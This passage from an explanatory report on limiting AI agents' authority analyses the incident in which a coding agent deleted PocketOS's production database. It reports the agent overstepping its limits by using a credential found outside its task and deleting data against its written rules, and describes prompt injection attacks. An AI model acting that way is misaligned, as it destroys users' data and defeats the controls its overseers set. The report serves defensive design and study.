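3. The agent ran into a credential that did not match, and chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
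4. It looked for an API token and found Crane's, in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
5. It sent a single call, volumeDelete, with that token and the volume's identifier.
6. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. It held the production database.

The deletion appears to have happened on Friday 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened the afternoon before, and that Railway had promoted its service for AI agents on 23 April, the day before the incident. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

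It is less clear why a repair to staging destroyed production data. When Crane asked the agent, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but this one would be consistent with Railway's design. According to Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, a volume has an instance in each environment, and the deletion call deletes the volume and all its data. In August a customer looked for a call that deletes only one instance and found none, according to the forum post *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says that the two environments shared a volume at PocketOS.

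### Whether every token was "effectively root"

Crane blamed Railway's tokens more than the agent. He wrote that Railway did not limit them by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root" (root is the Unix account that can do anything). He had created the token only to manage web addresses, and said he had no warning that it could also delete volumes.

Abdelwahab replied that Railway had four levels of access:

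- An account token reaches everything in a customer's account.
- A workspace token reaches one workspace.
- A project token reaches one project, and a customer can limit it to one environment.
- An OAuth grant gives an outside application the permissions that the user approves.

The token the agent found was an account token, the widest of these. Abdelwahab wrote that "the right scope existed", but conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make it obvious to customers which one to pick.

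Crane was wrong about environments, since Railway's *Public API Reference* described project tokens limited to a single environment in January 2026, three months before the deletion. He was also wrong about resources, at least at the level of a whole workspace or project.

Crane was right about operations, which mattered more for his task. Railway's *Public API* documentation separates tokens by how much of a customer's account they can reach, and describes no way to create one that can change web addresses but not delete volumes. OAuth grants do have permission levels, but Railway designed them for applications that act for other people, and Crane was using a command-line tool for his own firm.

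It is therefore doubtful that a project token would have saved the database. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, managing them required a project token for production, where the volume also was. That token might still have lacked permission to delete the volume. About two years earlier, in *API key with restricted scope?*, a thread on Railway's customer forum, a user called pascal found that project tokens couldn't run some queries even within their own project. But Railway's documentation doesn't say whether they can delete a volume. A staging token would have been more likely to keep the agent out of production, but it couldn't have managed live addresses.

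The same thread shows how customers end up with tokens that have broader access than they need. The customer wanted a key for a single project but kept getting "Not Authorized". Respondents twice suggested using an account token instead. He worked out from how Railway's own tool behaved that project tokens need a different header. The documentation did not mention this, so he sent Railway a correction.

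In a thread from mid-2026, another customer, Weber, could not get a workspace token to work. Someone replied that he should create an account token instead, by choosing "No workspace" from a menu, and noted that it would reach all his workspaces. An account token made sense for the query he was testing, which reads personal account data, but he had said that he wanted to manage schedules and monitor deployments on one project. The "No workspace" label is also unhelpful, because it sounds like less access than one workspace but means access to all of them.

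The two forum threads support Abdelwahab's own explanation that the easiest route through Railway's settings led to a token with more access than the job required, though they can't show how common this is. Choosing the narrowest credential has to be at least as easy as choosing the widest, or customers under pressure will choose the widest. This is the same principle of psychological acceptability, applied to the people who create credentials for programs.

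### The backups and the recovery

Crane could not restore the database from its backups, because they had disappeared with it. Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume, and its documentation listed this among the feature's limitations: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane objected that a copy lost in the same accident as the original is not a backup. His most recent other copy was three months old.

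He alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored the old copy and spent the Saturday helping car rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had joined in the past three months were missing from the database, but the payment system was still billing them.

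On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. News reports from the first weekend that describe a permanent loss are therefore out of date.

According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He wrote that the deletion call made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. So the data had survived, but for about three days PocketOS had no way of knowing that. A customer who can't tell whether its data survived has to act as though it is gone, which is harmful even when the provider later recovers it. Crane called for providers to publish how long a recovery will take, and Railway's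 success in recovering the data doesn't weaken his complaint on this point.

### What Railway changed

Railway waited 48 hours before destroying a volume deleted in its dashboard, so the customer could cancel the deletion, but it destroyed volumes deleted through the API immediately. After the incident, Railway added the same 48-hour soft delete to the API. It also began delaying the deletion of backups and said it would review how customers choose a token.

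A person who deletes a volume in the dashboard can see its name and has to confirm. A program has neither protection, so the wait was most important for deletions made by programs, but it didn't apply to them.

Permanent deletion through an API is not unusual. Akamai and DigitalOcean's *How to Detach and Delete Volumes* both warn that deleting a volume is irreversible. Railway was unusual because deletion worked differently through the dashboard and the API. A customer who had learned about the 48-hour window from the dashboard could reasonably have expected it to apply everywhere.

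The soft delete is a good repair for this accident, and it would work for any caller, human or not. It doesn't cover several similar ones:

- Wiping a volume. muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked Railway's forum for help after replacing a database volume in May. The reply said the 48 hours apply when a customer deletes a volume, and apparently not when a customer wipes it.
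- Destroying data from inside the database. docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, had run a database command that erased a company's tables, and asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply was that Railway could not reverse individual database commands, because the volume itself was intact.
- Losing the backups with the volume. In August 2026 Railway still warned that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and told customers to export copies of the database if they wanted protection against losing the volume.

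Railway has changed less about the tokens. According to its documentation, an account token can still perform any API action that its owner can. If Crane stored the same token for the same purpose today, an agent could still find it and delete the volume, but he would have 48 hours to notice.

Railway prefers that agents not use such tokens. It offers a connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. The user signs in through a browser and picks the workspaces and projects to share, and the agent gets a short-lived token and a fixed set of tools. This solves the problem of the token in the file. But an agent can still misuse a predefined tool, and whether that does serious damage depends on what the tool can do. Abdelwahab's claim that with predefined tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

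### Access control or the agent's choice

Commentators disagree about what caused the incident. An article on Mondaq, a site for legal and professional commentary, argues that it was an ordinary failure of access control. The token had too many permissions, deletion needed no confirmation, and the backups were deleted along with the data. On this view, an employee or contractor taking a shortcut could have done the same. The article wrongly calls the deletion command unauthenticated. But the command carried a valid token, which Railway's API checked, and that supports the article's argument.

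An incident reported eleven days earlier is good evidence for this view. In *Postgress volume lost*, posted on 13 April, Railway customer antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting a production database with the same API call. The customer had two conflicting volumes and deleted the wrong one. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour wait applied only to the dashboard. So Railway's staff knew about the gap before the agent used it, and a person's mistake had already shown the damage it could cause.

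The other view is that the agent's choice was the cause. The OECD entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the harm to the agent's autonomous decision. It is not strong support, because an AI system wrote its summary and the OECD says such entries do not represent its official views. Abdelwahab makes the case better. He points out that nobody told the agent to delete a database, and that a person who runs a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. He works for Railway, whose API deleted the data, so he has a reason to stress the agent's part, just as Crane had a reason to stress Railway's.

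The difference between the two deletions in April supports Abdelwahab. The customer on 13 April wanted to delete a volume and chose the wrong one. The agent was working on a task in staging that didn't require deleting anything, and it went looking for a credential that nobody had given it. A careful employee would probably not have done that, and one who did would have known it was outside the job. Crane had given the agent written rules against destructive actions, and it broke them. He concluded that such rules are only advice to a model, and that the API and its tokens have to enforce the limits.

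In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, combined the two views when he called the incident "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". That seems about right. The deletion would not have happened that afternoon without the agent's choice, but that choice would have done little harm if the token had covered only web addresses, or if the API had waited 48 hours before deleting the data. Those two limits are also the ones a provider can rely on, because they work equally against a careless customer, a faulty script or a thief.

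The agent makes the limits more urgent. Crane's token had sat in its file without causing trouble because the people who knew about it used it only for web addresses. They did so out of habit, and nothing in the token enforced that restriction. An agent that searches files for something to solve its problem does not have that habit.

In practice, an agent can do whatever is permitted by its own credential or any other credential it can read. In the same ITPro article, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point recommends giving each agent its own account with narrow permissions. This is good advice, but it would not have protected PocketOS by itself, because the agent used a token that belonged to someone else.

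Larkmoor was about to give its diagnosis agent its own narrow credential and take no further steps. It first searched the agent's machine and found three old tokens in configuration files, one of which could delete storage volumes on any cluster.

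## Setting an AI agent's authority for one task

Larkmoor deleted the three old tokens and gave its diagnosis agent a credential of its own. To decide on the scope, Larkmoor read 90 days of the agent's calls, the same method that had worked for the pipeline. The agent had used 41 permissions, but a typical diagnosis needed only five, and which five depended on the fault.

A role with all 41 permissions would give the agent about eight times as many as a typical task needs, and the agent may still need another the first time it encounters an unfamiliar error. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a tool's output also affects which tool an agent calls next.

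Human operators also have roles that permit more than the current task requires. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) lists professional judgement, supervision and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation as restraints on how they use that access. An agent has no career to protect, so a provider can't count on it to leave a permission unused.

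An agent can also change what it does because of something it reads. The florist's error log might contain an instruction to fetch a password file, and a role broad enough for every diagnosis would probably give the agent permission to do so.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 paper.

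Even an ordinary program can be made to misuse its permissions. Suppose Larkmoor has a program that writes usage reports, and customers choose the file name for their own report. The program also records charges in Larkmoor's billing file, so it has permission to write there. If a customer enters the billing file's name, the program will overwrite everybody's bills. The customer couldn't have written to that file directly, but the program doesn't separate the permission it has for recording charges from the permission it needs for saving a report.

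An AI agent is easier to confuse, because a request can be any sentence. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has write access to the whole file system. When an insider from outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both.

The same guidance describes how an attacker could exploit a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. The attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, then sends crafted requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that an ordinary user could not. No alert goes off, and the audit log looks normal because a trusted agent took every step.

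Prompt injection is a newer form of the same problem. The attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it. In the procurement case, the compromised tool could return a supplier's quotation with a sentence telling the agent to approve the payment. The guidance warns that tools can send arbitrary instructions back to the model, though it doesn't explain how the crafted requests reach the agent.

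*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a report of a real incident in which an instruction planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The user's token permitted both actions.

Developers can train a model to distrust instructions in the text it reads, or run a separate classifier that looks for them. Both help, but both rely on guessing whether text is an instruction, and some guesses will be wrong. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) cites a study in which attacks on coding editors succeeded up to 84% of the time. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system should treat a model's output as a request for authorization, never as the authorization itself. On that view, a provider should assume that someone will eventually fool the agent, and should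 limit what the agent can do when that happens.

### Whose identity the agent uses

Before Larkmoor can limit the agent, it has to decide whose permissions the agent acts with. In its security advice on agents, Microsoft calls this a question that teams "consistently fail to answer cleanly".

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Whom the log names | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows its user's credential | Everything the user can do | The user | Nobody can tell the agent's actions from the user's |
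| The agent has its own identity | Everything the agent's own permissions cover | The agent | A user can get the agent to do things the user may not |
| The agent has its own identity and carries proof of delegation | Only what the delegation covers | Both | Every system the agent calls has to check the proof |

Borrowing the user's identity is the quickest option to set up, because the user is already registered in existing systems. But *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that agents should never impersonate users and should work only with authority a user has delegated to them.

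Giving the agent a separate identity is clearly better for the log, but without a delegation it can make the confused deputy problem worse. Larkmoor's agent diagnoses failures for all 5,000 customers. If the API checks only the agent's identity, a support operator can use the agent to read customer logs that the operator isn't allowed to read.

Proof of delegation prevents this. At Larkmoor, it works as follows:

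1. A support operator asks the agent to find out why the florist's deployment failed.
2. Larkmoor's authorization server checks that the operator may see the florist's logs.
3. The server issues a signed token, which names the operator, the agent instance, the florist and the permitted actions, and expires after 30 minutes.
4. The agent attaches the token to each call.
5. The API checks the signature, the expiry time, and whether the call is within the permitted actions. It logs both names.

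When a deployment fails at night, no operator has asked for anything, so Larkmoor treats the operator on duty as the user. That person will read the diagnosis and shouldn't learn anything from it that they couldn't look up themselves.

Microsoft advises keeping the agent's identity stable and making its permissions temporary, which is easier to manage than creating a new identity for every task. Larkmoor does this too. On a bad evening, its twelve instances share one agent identity, but each has its own token for one customer.

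OAuth can carry some of this information, but it has gaps. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify which documents the task concerns, who may receive them, or that access should end with the task. Newer extensions let a request include such details. Ibrahim and Li add that a token's contents can't change after a server issues it, and that OAuth handles chains of agents badly. Each handover between agents needs a further token. If the second agent uses a general credential instead, the last system in the chain can verify the caller but can't identify the person the work is for.

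### The intersection rule

An agent should be able to do something only if four conditions all hold. If *U* is the set of actions the user may take, *A* the set the agent may take, *T* the set the task needs and *O* the set the organization allows, the agent's effective authority is:

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T* ∩ *O*

The rule combines limits that researchers usually describe separately. Ibrahim and Li require checking both the agent's identity and the authority delegated to it. Shajari limits an agent's authority to what both the person it acts for and the applicable policy allow.

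For the florist's failed deployment, the rule gives these results:

| Action | User may | Agent may | Task needs | Larkmoor allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the florist's deployment log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Restart the florist's website | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read the log of a bakery with no open support request | No | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Post the florist's log to an outside forum | No | No | No | No | Refused |
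| Read last month's deployment logs for the florist | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |

The last row depends entirely on *T* and is the most debatable, since last month's logs might contain the explanation. Larkmoor can write down *U*, *A* and *O* in advance, but somebody or something has to estimate *T* for every new task.

The rule is most useful when an agent has many tools. The florist's website comes from a design studio, which keeps 12 clients' sites in 12 repositories and has connected Larkmoor's agent to all of them with a single GitHub token. With a broad token, GitHub's MCP server offers an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, according to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa. If every tool works on every repository, the agent has:

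40 × 12 = 480 tool-repository pairs

To diagnose the failure, it needs to read a file, list the recent changes and view one of them, all in the florist's repository:

3 × 1 = 3 pairs

Limiting the agent to three tools on one repository leaves 3 of the original 480 tool-repository pairs, or 0.6%. Neither limit is enough by itself, since three tools on all 12 repositories make 36 pairs, and all 40 tools on one repository make 40. The number of pairs also doesn't measure how much harm each can do. Of the original 480 pairs, 192 allow writing, and none of the remaining three do, which probably reduces the risk more than the drop in the total suggests.

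Agents can pass work to sub-agents, and each sub-agent should receive only part of the authority available for the task:

*E*(sub-agent) ⊆ *E*(task)

If the florist's log is very long, Larkmoor's agent gives it to a sub-agent to summarize. The sub-agent can read that one log and do nothing else. It is the agent most likely to encounter a planted instruction, so it makes sense to give it the tightest limit.

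Limiting an agent to a subset of permissions doesn't remove every risk, because permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. An agent can also influence another by writing to a file that the other reads. Parisel therefore recommends mapping which agents can affect each other, as well as reviewing their permissions one at a time. The map shows only what could happen, so it can identify combinations to check but can't prove that any of them is dangerous.

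### Five levels of restriction

The intersection rule determines what the agent may do. A provider can enforce it at five levels:

- Tool list: which tools the agent can see. Larkmoor's agent has a tool for reading logs and none for deleting volumes.
- Invocation: whether the agent may call a tool at this point in the task. It can request a test build once it has read the log, and only once per diagnosis.
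- Argument: which values it may put into a call. It can read logs, but only with the florist's customer number.
- Returned data: what comes back to the model. A filter removes passwords from the log before the agent sees it.
- Delegation: what it can pass to a sub-agent.

Many systems limit an agent's authority only by restricting its list of tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three sets of software for building agents: LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. By default, all three limit which tools an agent can use, but none also checks the values in each call and refuses the call unless a rule permits it. In a test, LangChain with its default settings carried out an unauthorized payout, while a checking program written by Mellafe Zuvic refused the identical call.

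For a hosting company, limits on a tool's arguments are usually the most important, because the same tool can reach a different customer when given a different customer number. A list of allowed tools can't restrict an agent to one customer unless someone builds a separate tool for each customer.

Returned data is the hardest level to control. A filter can detect a password in a standard format, but it will miss one that the florist's developer wrote in the middle of an error message. A filter that removes too much makes the log useless for diagnosis.

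### Whether agents choose the least powerful tool

This enforcement would be less necessary if agents chose the least powerful tool themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven models did so in 544 simulated scenarios. Six used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of the scenarios.

Each scenario had one task and six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful. Any of the six could complete the task. In one scenario, the task was to change an employee's manager. An ordinary tool did this through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications, while a more powerful one skipped them by writing directly to the database.

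The researchers then made the ordinary tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

Results ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, to below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

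The failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The 30% figure therefore needs the caveat that it describes agents whose first attempts often failed by design. It is still relevant to Larkmoor, whose agent starts work only after something has gone wrong.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It lowered the rate for one model from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised it for another from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at privilege worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

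Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios on eight models. For the models that both teams tested, most rates were similar or lower, but some differed a lot. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 12.9%, compared with 55.9% in the original study, so the exact percentages depend on the set-up. When they ran three small models without any failures, two of them, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios.

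Their main question was whether it helps to label each tool with its privilege, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They compared the labels with a written instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before moving to a stronger one. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, where the labels had their largest effect:

| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
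|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved how often the agent chose a powerful tool early but barely changed how often it ended up using one. It usually tried the three ordinary tools once each and then took a powerful one, although any of the ordinary tools would have worked on a second try. The original measure doesn't count these late choices, so it understates the problem.

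Caution can also leave tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without extra guidance. In most scenarios it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

Labels and instructions take little effort to add, and Larkmoor uses both. With both in place, Qwen3.5-397B still used a powerful tool in two out of five scenarios. If the tool hadn't been on its list, the rate would have been zero. A provider that can remove a tool shouldn't rely on labels and instructions to keep the agent from using it.

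### Systems that set authority for a task

Several research systems try to estimate what permissions a task needs and then enforce the estimate. In most of them, a language model proposes the permissions because it can interpret a request in ordinary language, and conventional software checks every call because it won't follow instructions planted in the text an agent reads.

CapScope, by Bouras and colleagues, sets a coding agent's authority for one task. They designed it for attacks like this one. A developer asks an agent to repair some failing tests. A main agent assigns one sub-agent to run the tests and another to edit the code. In the test output, an attacker has planted a claim that a signing key has changed and an instruction to put a new key in a particular file. The new key belongs to the attacker. The file is ordinary source code, so a list of forbidden files wouldn't protect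 it.

CapScope works in five steps:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a language model sees the developer's request and the names of the project's files. From these alone, it predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Conventional software checks the prediction and freezes it as the ceiling for the whole task. It stores the ceiling where no agent can change it.
3. The main agent receives its own permissions within the ceiling. It may only be able to read.
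4. When the main agent creates a sub-agent, it requests permissions for it. The software grants those inside the ceiling and drops the rest.
5. The software checks each call against the permissions of the particular agent that made it.

A permission in CapScope is a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and *φ* is a condition that the call's arguments must meet, such as "the file is in the src folder". A call goes ahead only if the agent holds a permission with the right effect and the arguments meet its condition. The sub-agent that runs the tests has no permission to write to source code, so if it acts on the note and tries to replace the key, the software blocks the call.

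In step 4, a sub-agent can receive permissions that the main agent doesn't have, as long as they are within the task's ceiling. This is sensible because the main agent can then delegate editing without being able to edit anything itself.

The researchers tested CapScope and three less restrictive arrangements on five Python repair tasks, with instructions planted in five kinds of place, including documentation, code comments and test output. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 300 runs, or 75 per arrangement. The planted instruction took effect in three runs under CapScope and in 33 to 47 under each of the others. The agent completed 68 repairs under CapScope and 68 to 72 under each of the others.

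This is a large reduction in successful attacks for a small loss of completed work, though the 300 runs covered only five tasks. Bouras and colleagues also describe what CapScope doesn't prevent. An agent can misuse a permission it needs. A permitted test command runs the project's own code, which may be malicious. Commands that search files can read outside the permitted folders, so CapScope doesn't keep data confidential. They recommend also running the agent in a sandbox.

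*Progent* (2025) lets a developer write rules that allow or forbid particular tool calls. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the rules can depend on conditions and specify what happens after a refusal, and a language model can draft them for each request. The rules can also change during the task, which suits an agent that discovers what access it needs as it works. But the model updating the rules may read a planted instruction and loosen them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe Progent as narrowing its rules automatically but widening them only with approval, which reduces this risk if the approver understands the request. CapScope avoids the risk by fixing the agent's maximum authority before the agent reads anything an outsider wrote, but it then can't adapt without a person's approval.

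MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues, starts from the OAuth scopes that services already offer. It records which scopes include others, gives each a weight, and computes the set with the lowest total weight that covers the task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether there is only one best answer, and there may be several. Suppose Larkmoor's agent could find a fault either by reading all of the florist's repository or by reading one settings file in each of the studio's 12 repositories. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so both are candidates for least privilege, and someone has to decide which would be worse to lose. Larkmoor would let the agent read the florist's repository, because the task would then involve only one customer's data.

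Short-lived tokens and call limits are simpler than any of this but are a poor substitute. *AgentCap* (2026) compared the approaches in a small scenario with planted instructions. A system that checked each call against the task blocked all three malicious calls. One that limited only the token's lifetime and the number of calls let eight calls through before the allowance ran out. In a separate scenario, AgentCap gave the agent only four of the eight available permissions and still allowed every legitimate action.

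### False denials and elastic least privilege

Tight limits can stop an agent from doing its job, because it may fail whenever it needs a permission that nobody predicted.

The measure for this is the rate of false denials, meaning the share of legitimate calls that the system refuses. Even a low rate adds up over a long task. If the system wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate calls, and a diagnosis takes 20 calls, the chance that it refuses at least one is:

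1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

This assumes the refusals are independent. In practice they tend to cluster, because one missing permission affects the same kind of task every time.

Published results look encouraging but are limited. Mellafe Zuvic's checking program refused none of ten legitimate calls, but with so few calls, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 26%. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) also reports no refusals of legitimate actions. Their system issues short-lived permissions based on the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tools' definitions and the current environment. In both cases, the people who built the system also tested it.

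False denials also weaken security indirectly, because an operator who tires of them may give the agent full access. Asking a person to approve every extra permission avoids these denials, but that person then has to read a stream of requests.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa offer a compromise they call elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an outer limit in advance, and the agent can borrow further permissions within that limit without asking anyone. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, and each borrowed permission expires. Some combinations are forbidden however much budget remains, such as reading text from outsiders, reading private data and sending information out in the same session.

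The cost depends on how powerful the permission is and how close the session is to a forbidden combination. In their example, holding read access costs 1 unit a minute and write access costs 3. A multiplier applies to everything the agent has borrowed:

*s* = 1 ÷ (1 − *φ*)

Here *φ* is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already has, and is unrelated to the *φ* in CapScope. With one of the three elements, *s* is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the system always refuses the third element.

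Suppose an agent is repairing a public project and has already read comments from outsiders, one of the three elements. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public project lets the agent send information out, which is a second element, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that asks for both at the start and keeps them for 20 minutes uses 240 units. One that reads first, gets write access only for the repair and then gives it up uses 93, including a small addition for repeated requests.

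The paper also describes a simulated attack in which a planted comment tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The rule against the forbidden combination stopped the publication. The budget limited the agent to eight private repositories, which it held for 11 to 18 minutes each. The paper presents the simulation as an illustration, with parameters chosen by the researchers, so it isn't evidence of how a real agent would behave.

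Elastic least privilege resolves part of the objection, because an agent that unexpectedly needs to read a second file can do so without being refused or having to ask a person. But legitimate work can still require a forbidden combination. For example, moving code from a private project to a public one needs an exception from the owner. An attacker could also block the agent's real work by making it use up its budget.

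The idea also assumes that an agent will economise when it can see the costs. The rerun of the 544 scenarios, which shares three authors with this proposal, partly tested this and found that labels with costs mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. No budget enforced the costs, so an agent lost nothing by ignoring them. An enforced budget might work better. For now, most of the protection comes from the outer limit and the forbidden combinations, which don't depend on the agent's preferences.

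Like just-in-time access for operators, a budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, but not how much damage it can do in that time. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa say that permissions whose misuse can't be undone should either be forbidden or require approval for each use.

Larkmoor adopted a simple version without prices. Its agent starts each diagnosis with permission to read one customer's log, configuration and recent changes. It can borrow a few other read permissions for the same customer for ten minutes at a time. It can't borrow write permissions or any permissions for another customer.

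In the first month, the API refused 84 of the agent's 6,000 calls. The server team reviewed all 84 and judged 60 of the calls legitimate, a false denial rate of about 1%. Of those 60, 48 were refused because some customers keep their settings in a second repository, so Larkmoor added that repository to the baseline for those customers. In three of the 24 justified refusals, the agent had found another customer's number in an error message and tried to read that customer's log.

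## Approving and undoing consequential actions

Larkmoor's diagnosis agent could read but couldn't change anything. After its first month, the support operators asked Larkmoor to let it do more, because it often diagnosed a fault correctly at 3 a.m. and the operator on duty then typed in the repair it had suggested. Larkmoor agreed to give it some tools that make changes. Task-specific authority can limit such a tool to the right customer's systems, but it can't ensure that a particular change is a good idea. For some changes, someone has to judge that when the agent is about to make them.

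### Sorting actions by consequence

Larkmoor asks three questions about each action:

- Reach: which customers and outsiders can it affect?
- Reversibility: can Larkmoor put everything back as it was?
- Cost of delay: what happens if the action waits an hour?

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is hard to estimate at first, because a new agent has no record of mistakes. The harm from delay matters more to a hosting company, because its customers are often offline while they wait.

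Reversibility takes the most explaining. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide it into five classes and suggest a policy for each:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example at Larkmoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Let the agent act | Read a deployment log |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Let the agent act, then notify someone | Change a private build setting after saving the old one |
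| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or set a budget in advance | Order an extra server, which Larkmoor can cancel for a fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Change a customer's database password |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never let the agent act alone | Send a customer's log to an outside company |

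R1 has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the principal must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An audit log that records the old value may meet only the first condition.

The same tool can belong to different classes depending on its arguments. Even a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading data, can run a function that changes data.

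People can also disagree about which class a tool belongs in. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI system's help, 75 of the new ratings matched the originals and 67 were higher, partly because of different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. A provider therefore has to classify tools for its own systems. It can't rely on the hints that a tool's developer can attach in MCP, such as "read-only" or "destructive", because the hints implied a different class from the label for 118 of 481 tools.

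### Choosing a control

Larkmoor considers four controls, in this order:

1. Let the action run if a mistake would do little harm.
2. Make it reversible by saving the earlier state first.
3. Delay it, and tell someone who can cancel it.
4. Require approval.

| Action | Reach | Can Larkmoor undo it? | Cost of an hour's delay | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a website that is down | One customer | There is little to undo | The site stays down | Let it run |
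| Put back a website's previous version | One customer | Yes, if it saves the current version | The site stays down | Make it reversible |
| Delete a customer's old builds | One customer | No | Almost none | Delay it for seven days |
| Send a customer's log to an outside company | The customer and anyone named in the log | No | Usually small | Require the customer's approval |
| Change a setting on a whole cluster | 500 customers | The setting, but not an outage it causes | Varies | Require a second operator's approval |

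The first row departs from Waghmare and Sufi's policy, which puts changes to availability in R3, so the agent would have to ask before every restart. That is sensible when the website is working, but here it is already down, and waiting for approval only prolongs the outage.

Approval comes last because it takes up people's attention. Most of the alternatives have to be ready before the agent starts work. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives a simple proof that once an agent has taken an action it can't exactly undo, no later planning can avoid the consequences. The remedies are to build ways of reversing actions into the tools, or to postpone irreversible steps.

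Approval blocks an action until someone agrees to it, but a delayed action goes ahead unless someone objects, so a delay is safe only if someone is likely to notice. Railway's 48-hour soft delete works well for a live database, whose owner will notice within minutes that it is gone, but less well for an archive that nobody opens until tax time. Larkmoor emails the customer a list of the builds it is about to delete.

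The operator or the system's designer should decide which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate advises against leaving that decision to the agent, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge whether to ask. The agency's examples of actions for human review include resetting systems, sending data out over the network, and deleting critical records or logs. After the gym-class incident, it advised human approval particularly where agents deal with third-party services or other users.

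### OpenAI's terms for what an agent can do

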